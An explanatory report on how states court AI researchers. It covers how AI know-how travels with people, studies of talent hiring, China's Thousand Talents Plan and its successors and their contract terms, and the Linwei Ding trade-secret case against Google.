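# How states recruit and court individual AI researchers

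## How AI expertise travels with people

A modern AI model requires computing power, data, and knowledge of how to combine them. A government that lacks a capability can seek any of the three. It can buy or smuggle the specialised chips that supply computing power, steal a finished model by copying its weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained system), or pursue the people who know how to build such systems. Many of these people work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. A proliferation channel is any route by which a capability spreads to states that did not have it. Courting is any effort by a state, or a body acting for it, to gain a researcher's knowledge through offers, money, honours or contact, whether lawful or unlawful, open or hidden. Mass querying of a model to harvest its outputs, the subject of a White House accusation in April 2026,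 is a separate channel because it requires an account on the service but no researcher.

This knowledge is very valuable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need roughly eight times as much computing power as a rival using current ones.

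### What never reaches a published paper

Researchers publish their successes, but the rest of their work is harder to find in print. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of it. Hugging Face, a company that builds open models and datasets, wrote the playbook after training SmolLM3, a small, 3-billion-parameter language model, on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team describes restarting a run after a trillion tokens, sudden spikes in the loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce), and a bug in the code for splitting the model across chips that quietly damaged the results. Some changes that looked good in small tests failed at full scale.

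The team considers the choice and cleaning of data the biggest influence on the final model, and intuition is a poor guide to which data will help. Scientific papers, for example, often fail to help and can make small models worse because their style is so narrow and specialised, even though they look like ideal training material. A researcher who has already seen that experiment fail doesn't need to repeat it.

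Expertise also includes judgement about what to try next. A training setup has dozens of interacting parts that a team could change, and nobody has the computing power to test every combination, so the skill is largely in choosing which experiments to run. The Hugging Face team thinks people learn this by doing, and that a group that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now do the main training for a model like Meta's Llama 3. If that is right, a state that wants this skill doesn't need to attract many people.

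Much of what AI labs spend goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending on research computing. The final training run, which produces the released model, accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

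In principle, then, a rival who learns the results could avoid most of the cost. The evidence that this happens is weak. A company that copies the leaders should spend a larger share on its final training runs, and MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one uncertain family of models is excluded.

### Documents, insights and tacit knowledge

A researcher's knowledge takes several forms, which travel in different ways. Documents, such as code, configuration files, experiment logs, design notes and slides, are the simplest form and can be copied exactly. A full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to memorize, so taking documents usually means moving files, which can leave a trace. Documents also go out of date quickly, because a configuration written for one cluster and one version of the code is of limited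 use on another.

An algorithmic insight is knowledge of which training methods, data choices and designs work, brief enough to state in a few words and remember. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Before its inventors published it, a competitor could have learned the core of it from a few sentences and used it on every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Sometimes the only useful information is that something can be done.

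An insight loses value when something better replaces it or when someone else finds it independently, and in AI the second can happen within months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other labs followed within months. However, OpenAI had kept that work quiet for about ten months before the release, so its advantage lasted longer than the time rivals took to catch up afterward.

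In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the information gained by working at a frontier lab is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck is a well-connected outsider who hears plenty of gossip, and the guess concerns information useful for making AI go well. A foreign ministry with no contacts in the labs starts with less information, and it would care more about training methods, which Buck considers the least important kind of inside knowledge for safety.

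Gaps between models are another rough gauge of a secret's value. According to Epoch AI, the best models with openly downloadable weights have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Those lags reflect differences in computing power as well as in knowledge, so they can't isolate that value.

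Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, follows the philosopher Michael Polanyi in separating it from codified knowledge, the rules and procedures that fit in a manual. In Ide's economic model, a novice can learn it only by working alongside an expert. An engineer who can tell from a spike in the loss whether to stop a training run has this kind of knowledge, and probably couldn't turn it into a complete set of instructions. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly because the expert has to be there. It probably stays useful longer than an insight, because the habit of tracking down faults carries over to the next design, while a particular setting doesn't. That last point is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured it.

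The same training recipe can exist as code on a server, a page of notes and the memories of the people who made it. Securing the server does not affect the notes or what those people remember.

### How expertise differs from weights and chips

AI expertise is harder to confine than chips or model weights. Customs officers can count chips, and a seller who ships one no longer has it. A thief can copy weights without the owner losing them, but the owner can keep the file on a few guarded servers. A researcher can also explain a method and still know it afterwards, but nobody can confine that knowledge to a server.

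Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they remain one particular model. An insight or a skilled person helps to build the next model and the one after that, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single set of weights. They add that a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Chip and weapons programmes have run into similar limits. Epoch AI doubts that copied know-how could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept advancing. Labs that gain know-how from rivals also lose some of their own to them.

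Nobody can take expertise back from the person who has it. Ide notes that apprentices can't borrow against their future skill because no lender could repossess it, and governments can't repossess it either. A court that can order a company to delete files can't make a person forget what they know. Copied model weights are nearly as hard to recover, but they stay as they were when they were stolen, while a person keeps learning.

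The law also treats the cases very differently. Stealing weights is a crime, and so is exporting controlled chips without a licence, but changing jobs usually is not. An employer can hold a departing researcher to a non-disclosure agreement or sue over a trade secret, and AI companies are increasingly filing trade secret suits. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the rise in such suits against competitors and former employees to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. In late November 2026, OpenAI countersued Apple in one such dispute (Hines 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*).

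Some of those who leave may not know they are carrying anything secret. The RAND team asked specialists in AI and security to rate how feasible various ways of obtaining insights would be. The specialists judged former employees a workable source even for the weakest class of adversary, roughly one amateur with a few days and $1,000. Human contact in general worried them more than hacking. These ratings are the opinions of about twenty people and don't measure how often such leaks occur.

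### What studies of hiring show

Economists have long suspected that firms learn by hiring, and large collections of online career records now let them test this for AI. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track how AI workers moved among over 16,000 American companies. They then estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to inputs such as capital and labour, and added the AI investments of the firms from which each company had hired its AI staff. If workers brought nothing useful from their previous employers, this added term should make no difference to output.

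Companies that hired from heavy investors in AI were substantially more productive, and the effect was two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary information technology. The researchers cite Tambe and Hitt's 2014 estimate that, for ordinary information technology, firms that hired experienced staff gained 20% to 30% of what the original employers earned on their own investment.

Successful companies attract good people, so the productivity may come before the hiring. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect who can move for reasons unrelated to a company's success. The result still held.

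Hiring brought large gains when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation, and little gain otherwise. The researchers think this is because people at such companies see a whole project through, from the data to the finished product, and so have more to pass on.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records in 58 countries to study how AI workers move between firms. They found that the top tenth of hiring firms took 73% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Firms that became more central in this network tended to have a higher market value the following year, by about 2.3% for a typical increase in centrality. This correlation may simply reflect investors liking companies that hire well.

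Neither study measured what happens when a researcher goes to work for a rival power, because Wang and colleagues looked only at American companies and Li and colleagues kept only moves between firms headquartered in the same region. Both also count AI workers of every kind, of whom frontier researchers are a tiny part. Both inferred the transfer of knowledge from what happened to the firms and did not observe it directly.

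### An invented example

Suppose a researcher, Lena, helps run training at a frontier lab for six months, then joins a developer abroad that has a tenth of the computing budget, taking no files with her.

She does take the knowledge that two fashionable methods failed at scale, that one way of filtering data worked far better than anyone expected, and roughly which settings made the training unstable. She can also recognise a training run that is about to go wrong. All of that is useful in her first week. The code, logs, cleaned dataset and cluster stay behind, and so do the colleagues who understood the parts she never worked on. The loss of those colleagues is easy to underrate. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust, shared institutional knowledge and teams that have worked together.

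Suppose the old lab has a budget of 1,000 units and uses 100 of them on its final training run. Lena's new employer has 100 units and, without her, would use 80 on experiments and 20 on its final run. If her knowledge of which experiments failed at the old lab halves the number her new employer needs, it has 60 units left for the final run. The old lab's run is then less than twice as large, instead of five times as large. Halving the experiments is a generous assumption, and the old lab has meanwhile started on its next model. Within a year, most of the specific facts Lena brought will be public or obsolete, but her new colleagues will keep whatever they learned by working next to her.

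She is probably safe legally so far. Copying the configuration file would have given her old employer a strong case, while memorising the numbers in it could have led to years of legal argument.

### The forms of courting

Recruitment is the most direct form of courting and the only one that reliably transfers tacit knowledge, because the expert is present every day. The offer may be a permanent post, a part-time post alongside the researcher's existing job, or a place in a talent programme. Talent programmes are state schemes that use money, posts or research support to attract experts from abroad.

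An invited talk costs far less and works well for gathering insights, which can be shared in conversation. The lecture may contain nothing sensitive, and the questions at dinner may matter more. Intelligence officers call this elicitation, which means drawing out information through ordinary conversation so that the speaker doesn't notice the purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to it because people in their field value open discussion and researchers often can't tell which details their employer considers secret.

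Research contracts and grants pay for months or years of joint work, which gives the funder some of the access that recruitment brings. The RAND team also warns that an innocent-looking investment or grant can give the payer leverage over an institution, which the payer can later use to demand access. A state can also pay for written reports. The client might first ask for a summary of published research and then for something less public. States can also buy data, the ingredient that Hugging Face's team ranks first, and can do so through a front organisation, which hides who controls or pays for it.

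Any of these can be open or hidden, and lawful or unlawful, and the two questions are separate.

| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | A state university advertises a chair and names the ministry that funds it. | A consultancy buys a review of published papers without naming its government client. |
| **Unlawful** | A state laboratory announces that it has hired an engineer, who brings along a former employer's code. | An intelligence officer poses as a recruiter and pays for confidential files. |

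Secrecy alone rarely makes an approach illegal, though it can when a researcher fails to declare outside income as required. An open approach can also be illegal because of what the researcher hands over. The same relationship can move from one category to another. For example, after the researcher has accepted money from the consultancy, its second request may be for unpublished results.

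## The Thousand Talents Plan and its successors

China's Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of the state talent programmes, began in 2008 with the aim of recruiting top scientists to work in China. It drew suspicion abroad because recruits could often keep their American posts while also working in China, according to Axios's *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Many of the documents behind the plan are public, and they show how such a programme runs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a number of them, and its *Translation Snapshot* (2023) gathers nine that Chinese bodies issued between 2011 and 2020.

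### From the call to the contract

A foreign scientist usually can't apply to these schemes alone. A Chinese university, company or institute has to find the candidate and submit the application. CSET's *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2020) is a translation of the 2011 procedure for experts without Chinese ancestry, which had five steps:

1. The employer approached a candidate and reached a preliminary understanding.
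2. The employer sent a report on the candidate to the office for foreign experts in its province or ministry.
3. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs, which ran this branch of the plan, had specialists evaluate the candidate.
4. A separate advisory group reviewed the names, and a central working group on overseas recruitment approved them.
5. The employer signed a work contract with the expert.

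The expert had to work in China for at least nine months a year for three consecutive years. In return, the central government paid 1 million yuan, about $140,000, and the employer added 3 to 5 million yuan for research. The expert also got an official title and favourable treatment on housing, medical care and tax. An expert who broke the contract could have to repay part of the subsidy. Most of these terms resemble those of a well-funded visiting chair, but the rules came from the Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments.

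The youth branch, for scientists under 40, was more competitive. CSET's *Situation Report on CAS' Work on the "Youth Thousand Talents Program"* (2020), a translation of an internal account of the first round in 2011, describes the selection process. Three specialists read each application, and two of them had to approve it. Between seven and eleven outside reviewers then considered the remaining applications, and panels of earlier Thousand Talents recruits made the final assessment. Applicants with an average score of 85 or more received 3 million yuan for laboratory research or 2 million for theory. Those who scored between 70 and 85 received 1 million yuan less, and those who scored lower received nothing. Of 1,033 applicants, 718 passed the first stage, 215 the second and 152 the last, a success rate of about 15%.

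The report came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a large state research body that was unhappy with its own institutes. They had nominated 204 people, three quarters of them from the United States, but 63 of its 107 units had nominated nobody. CAS blamed a lack of earlier contact with researchers abroad and planned to write to the heads of those units. It also decided that people who qualified for the youth plan but didn't apply would generally get no support from its own older scheme, the Hundred Talents Program. Such pressure on institutes with poor nomination records could explain some of the unsolicited invitations that scientists abroad receive.

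Recruiters also work outside China. The analyst Alex Joske identified 600 overseas recruitment stations in a study for an Australian think tank, summarised in the National Association of Scholars' *Hunting the Phoenix*. Zwetsloot (2020), in *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, noted that many Chinese professional associations abroad receive Party support for advertising the schemes.

### What recruits agreed to

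Official rules describe how the plan's managers wanted it to work. The best source for the terms that individual scientists accepted is a set of contracts that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes as examples of malign foreign talent recruitment programs (MFTRP), the category in US law for schemes with listed harmful terms. The NSF has removed the names and identified the host only as belonging to a "country of concern", but one contract mentions the "Organization Department", which points to China.

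Four of the contracts cover different jobs. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 3* is for a full-time post, and the candidate signed it before the selection. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 5* and 2016 *Employment Contract* are for part-time posts. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 1* covers a consultancy for a professor at an American university.

| Contract | Time owed to the host | Claim on results | Leaving early |
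|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, signed 2013 | At least nine months a year for three years | Host owns them | Three months' notice, host's consent and official approval |
| Part-time, 2018–2022 | More than two months a year for five years | Host owns them | Three months' notice, host's consent and official approval |
| Part-time, signed 2016 | At least 60 days a year for five years | Host owns them, unless both sides agree to share | Six months' notice, host's consent and return of unspent research money |
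| Consultancy | Up to 30 days in the academic year and 20–30 in summer, for about three years | Home university's existing rights stand | Mutual consent |

The full-time contract and the 2018 part-time contract have nearly the same ownership clause, but its effects are very different. Someone who works full time for one university expects it to own what they invent there. The part-time recruit could spend almost ten months of the year elsewhere, and the contract refers to a research team in the United States. Yet the host claimed all results from the whole five-year term. It also wanted to be the only employer named on the recruit's papers, and it restricted where anyone could turn the results into products. Read literally, these terms would credit the host with research that an American university had paid for.

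The same contract set a target of 30 to 35 papers and 10 to 15 patents. It also required the American team to take in doctoral students and visiting scholars almost every year. Although the recruit might go abroad for only two months, these visitors could gain tacit knowledge by watching the American laboratory at work for much longer.

Under the 2016 contract, both sides had to keep its contents secret from third parties. A scientist with another job couldn't fully disclose the arrangement to the other employer without breaking that clause.

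The consultant, a professor, wrote an explanation for the American university that listed the duties, the days involved and the expected benefits. An annex to the contract recognised the professor's existing duty to disclose inventions and assign them to the home institution. The NSF still groups this contract with the others, so disclosure evidently wasn't enough to set it apart. Its terms included bidding for the host country's key national projects and recruiting members for a research centre there.

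All the contracts include reporting duties in some form. Another NSF *Employment Contract*, for a US citizen on $50,000 a month, required the university to send its final assessment to national government departments. The "up to nine months a year" of work could include applying for patents and organising conferences from elsewhere. A Chinese Academy of Sciences template, *中国科学院国际人才计划* (2022), let the recruit do the whole job from abroad, with regular reports by video call, email or messaging app. The stated reason is the pandemic, which is plausible, but the template also shows that a host can run such a post without the recruit ever travelling.

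### After 2018

Zwetsloot reports that the Thousand Talents Plan aimed to recruit 2,000 people in ten years and recruited around 7,000. In *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military*, CSET counted 3,586 people on public lists of youth awards from 2011 to 2018. Two thirds of them were working in the United States when they received the offer.

China stopped promoting the plan in 2018, while American authorities were investigating scientists. The Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed and reorganised it the following year. Under the ministry's new scheme for foreign experts, employers still applied for the people they wanted. According to CSET's *2020 National Foreign Expert Project Application Guide*, approved experts received ministry money and had to be reviewed again when a project ended.

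A less publicised scheme called Qiming ("enlightenment") seems to have taken over the most lucrative offers. In an investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023) and South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, Reuters drew on three people with knowledge of the matter and more than 500 government documents. Reuters concluded that China had revived the Thousand Talents Plan under a new name about two years after it stopped promoting the original, and identified the main replacement as Qiming, a programme under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Typical signing bonuses ranged from 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), with subsidies for buying a home. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) places Qiming in a line of recruitment schemes that goes back through the Thousand Talents and Hundred Talents plans to the 1980s. The public record on Qiming is much thinner than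 on the original plan and doesn't include contracts like the NSF's.

Other offers are made openly. Since 2021 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has run an overseas fund for young scientists that closely resembles the old youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan. The 2026 call, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南*, offers 1 to 3 million yuan over three years. Applicants must have been born in 1986 or later, hold a doctorate and normally have worked abroad continuously for 36 months since receiving it. They choose their own research direction, and foreigners without Chinese ancestry can apply.

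The host institute then adds its own money. In its invitation *北京量子院诚邀海外英才申报2026年优青(海外)项目* (2025), the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences offers a salary of at least 700,000 yuan, research funds of at least 3 million yuan for theorists and 10 million for experimentalists, and help with a flat, school places and a Beijing residence permit. Winners must resign from any job overseas and work full time in China for at least three years.

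Cities and districts recruit as well, and one programme in Shanghai received an application from Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer. China Services Info's *OVC launches global talent recruitment initiative* (2026) describes a Wuhan high-tech zone's offer for overseas researchers who are still negotiating with local employers. The Beijing notice *When Youth is in Its Prime* (2026) advertises awards of up to 2 million yuan for winners of a start-up competition. Local money can matter more than national money. China-UK Low Carbon College, part of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lists 22 selections under Shanghai's overseas talent scheme and six under the national one in its *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)*.

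China's next recruitment effort may be larger. Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposal for a "New Thousand Talents Program" in Beijing, which would seek 1,000 top scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in fields that include AI. Strider, a security company that sells intelligence on this subject, also reports a proposed immigration system for high-tech talent. China had already widened its work visa for foreign talent in 2017 to cover leading scientists and entrepreneurs.

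### Who came, and how they did

*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in *Science*, is the most careful evaluation and covers offers to the first four cohorts of the youth branch, starting in 2011. The sample included 339 scientists who accepted and 73 who declined and stayed overseas, according to Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists*. About 18% of the sample therefore refused an offer that included 500,000 yuan tax-free and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan.

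The recruits were strong researchers, but as a group their records before they returned were below the top tier. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, in journals of varying quality. Most of the gain came from papers on which the recruit was last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to bigger budgets and larger teams.

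The result is less surprising given how early many nominees were in their careers. In the first round, 76 of the 204 Chinese Academy of Sciences nominees were postdoctoral researchers, and only 20 held a foreign post equivalent to assistant professor or above. If the winners were similar, the award gave many of them their first laboratory while many of their peers abroad were still waiting for one. A grant of the same size abroad might have had the same effect.

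Paper counts are also a poor measure of the know-how that frontier labs worry about losing, because an engineer who leaves one for a Chinese developer might publish nothing.

Zwetsloot's evidence is also a reason to be careful with the figure of 7,000 recruits. Surveys of people who had returned to China found that many didn't know about the government schemes and had gone back for personal reasons or a good job. Some of the 7,000 would presumably have returned without the plan. Others didn't stay, and Chinese now has a word, *guihai*, for returnees who leave again. Between 2014 and 2018, about 90% of Chinese students with new AI doctorates from American universities remained in the United States. According to Zwetsloot, the main deterrent to returning was the importance of politics and personal connections in Chinese careers, which a signing bonus doesn't change.

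The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, similarly found, using newer data, that more researchers were returning to China but that the country was still struggling to attract the very best. In *Where China stands in the global race for talent*, Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi (2024) analysed almost 237,000 profiles from ORCID, a database in which researchers list their own education and jobs. Of those who began their higher education in China and continued it abroad, 43% ended up working in China. The share of this group's new jobs that were in China rose from around 37% in 2019 to more than 43%, then dropped back. The data are weakest on companies, where AI is strongest, because researchers who join companies usually stop updating their profiles.

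These schemes have mostly brought Chinese scientists home and have recruited very few foreigners without ties to China. The 2011 rules set a target of 500 to 1,000 non-Chinese experts over about ten years, but Zwetsloot puts the total for the scheme's first decade at 390. Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi also found that few non-Chinese experts came, and Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that very few non-Chinese researchers took up the youth awards.

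That may be changing without much help from the schemes. *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026), an AFP report, quotes academics who see China becoming popular even with researchers Beijing hasn't targeted, especially those early in their careers. They credit generous funding and the growing prestige of Chinese institutions. These are only impressions, but they fit Shi and colleagues' finding that resources matter a great deal to young scientists.

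### Competition or organised transfer

Much of this looks like ordinary competition for talent. Panels of scientists turned away 85% of applicants in the first round of the youth branch. According to CSET, a clear majority of youth awardees received offers from leading civilian universities, while about 300, or 8%, received them from 11 institutions in or close to the defence industry. The youth branch required full-time work in China. Wang, who co-wrote the *Science* study, told Axios that this reduced concerns about conflicts of interest and intellectual property.

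There is also evidence of an organised effort to acquire technology. Zwetsloot describes a Party strategy of encouraging Chinese citizens overseas to serve China from where they are, adopted because it was difficult to get people to return. A part-time contract with patent targets suits that strategy well. Strider (2022) counted 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. At least 59 had won places in the Thousand Talents Plan or its youth branch. Fifteen of the 162 had been permanent staff, and at least one of those fifteen had held a clearance for top secret nuclear information. The list shows that the plan reached people with very sensitive training, but not that any of them took secrets.

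One programme can serve both purposes, so the contract is a better guide to a particular offer than the scheme's label. The most useful thing to check is whether the contract requires the recruit to leave the old job. The new employer's claim on the recruit's results is normal if it does, as in the current NSFC scheme, but may cover work that someone else is paying for if it doesn't. Publication targets, yearly assessments and repayment clauses don't help much, since many universities and funding bodies use them.

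Secrecy is the next thing to look for. If both employers know about a concurrent post, they can negotiate over it, as the consultant's American university could. A clause that makes the contract itself confidential prevents this, and US prosecutors later brought cases over undeclared posts. Duties to place students in the foreign laboratory, or to get official permission before resigning, also go beyond what a visiting professorship normally needs.

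These terms reveal a conflict with an existing employer, not how much knowledge moves. A researcher who resigns openly and spends three years in Beijing passes all of these tests, but will probably share more tacit knowledge than a visitor who comes for 60 days. But a part-time recruit who still spends most of the year at a foreign lab can bring up-to-date knowledge on every visit.

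## Linwei Ding: a Google engineer who applied to a talent plan

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for about a year while he looked for opportunities in China, and later applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage is the more serious offence because it involves stealing secrets to benefit a foreign state. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. By October both sides were appealing.

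Many of the details are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The jury's verdict establishes the theft, subject to appeal, but not everything prosecutors alleged.

### The offer from Rongshu

Ding studied in China and California and worked for two chip-design companies before he joined Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped GPUs, the chips most AI developers use, run efficiently in Google's data centres. He also worked on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and on clustering, which links thousands of chips so they can share one training job.

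The Wire China, a publication on China's economy, described Ding's job search using messages shown at the trial. In August 2020 he began writing to a recruiter in China, who later introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience in developing GPUs. Another employer worried that Google engineers might struggle elsewhere because Google built so much of its own infrastructure.

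One introduction led to a job offer from Rongshu, a Beijing start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. Its chairman, Yuan Ye, spoke to Ding in May 2022 and in June offered to make him chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding accepted and didn't tell Google, although his contract barred outside work that conflicted with its business.

In August, when Ding had been uploading documents for three months, Yuan asked him whether confidentiality rules covered Moma, Google's internal website. Ding replied that they covered the documents, but that once a person has left the job, "knowledge is not" covered.

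### How the files left Google

Ding uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022, the same month as the call with Yuan. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Google had software to detect certain transfers out of its network, and prosecutors said Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection.

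The uploads continued until spring 2023. They totaled 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

Meanwhile, Ding and Yuan were trying to raise money for a business that would build computing clusters for AI. Three large investment firms turned them down in April 2023, and one, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding copied more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

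### Zhisuan and the Shanghai application

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023. A month later he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and funds start-ups, on behalf of his own company, Zhisuan. Zhisuan planned to sell software for managing large clusters. Prosecutors said that Ding used a fake email account to supply a reference in the name of a Google vice-president who had never met him, and downloaded a voice changer the day before a scheduled call. It's unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him and later took 7% of the company in return for its investment.

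State bodies became involved that autumn. Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus. He also met officials from a high-tech zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan. An internal memo of 14 December described a plan to sell services to government agencies and universities.

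In the same month Ding prepared an application to a talent programme based in Shanghai. In it he promised that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". National schemes usually relied on a Chinese employer to put a candidate forward, but Ding already had a Chinese company of his own. The indictment doesn't name the programme or mention any approach from the programme's staff or any award.

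### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about its employees, and the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and poach colleagues.

An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he wasn't looking for another job and had only wanted a record of his work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Nobody at Google yet knew about the earlier uploads or either Chinese company. Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

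Google learned from a tip on 29 December that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. It searched his network history and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google had therefore held the evidence in its logs for 19 months. Its first inquiry looked at one suspicious upload and took Ding's word about the rest. He might have left with the whole collection if he hadn't advertised his Google experience on a public stage.

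### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024 and added economic espionage in February 2025. Both offences require someone to steal a trade secret, but they differ mainly in who the thief means to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
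| What the thief must intend or know | Intends that benefit, and knows and intends that the theft will injure the owner | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit the foreign state |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign trade | Not required |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Result for Ding | Seven convictions stand | Judge acquitted him on seven counts |

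Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage counts dismissed before the trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments in 2025, Courthouse News reported. Under the statute, an employee who steals secrets intending to benefit a state can commit economic espionage even if the state didn't order or know about the theft and never receives the secrets.

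Timing was a difficulty for the prosecution because the charged thefts ran from June 2022 to April 2023, but the evidence about state customers came from September to December 2023. An engineer who copied files in April to enrich a start-up and first thought of selling to a ministry in September would have stolen trade secrets, but not for the ministry.

Prosecutors answered that a jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files from his cloud account to his laptop in December 2023, when he was certainly courting state customers, and argued that this was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria thought it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. He also told prosecutors that they hadn't presented the download to the jury as a theft.

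Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

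On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) reports $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

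In October the US government also acted outside the courts. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities under a law on significant thefts of American trade secrets (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). China's commerce ministry objected, saying that the country's progress in AI came from its own research.

### The defence's case

Ding's lawyers didn't dispute that he had copied notes or started a company in China, but they denied that the two were connected. He had kept copious notes since his first day at Google, on everything from chips to a self-help book, and they said the uploads were a personal record to help him remember his work. They added that planning a start-up while still employed was common in Silicon Valley.

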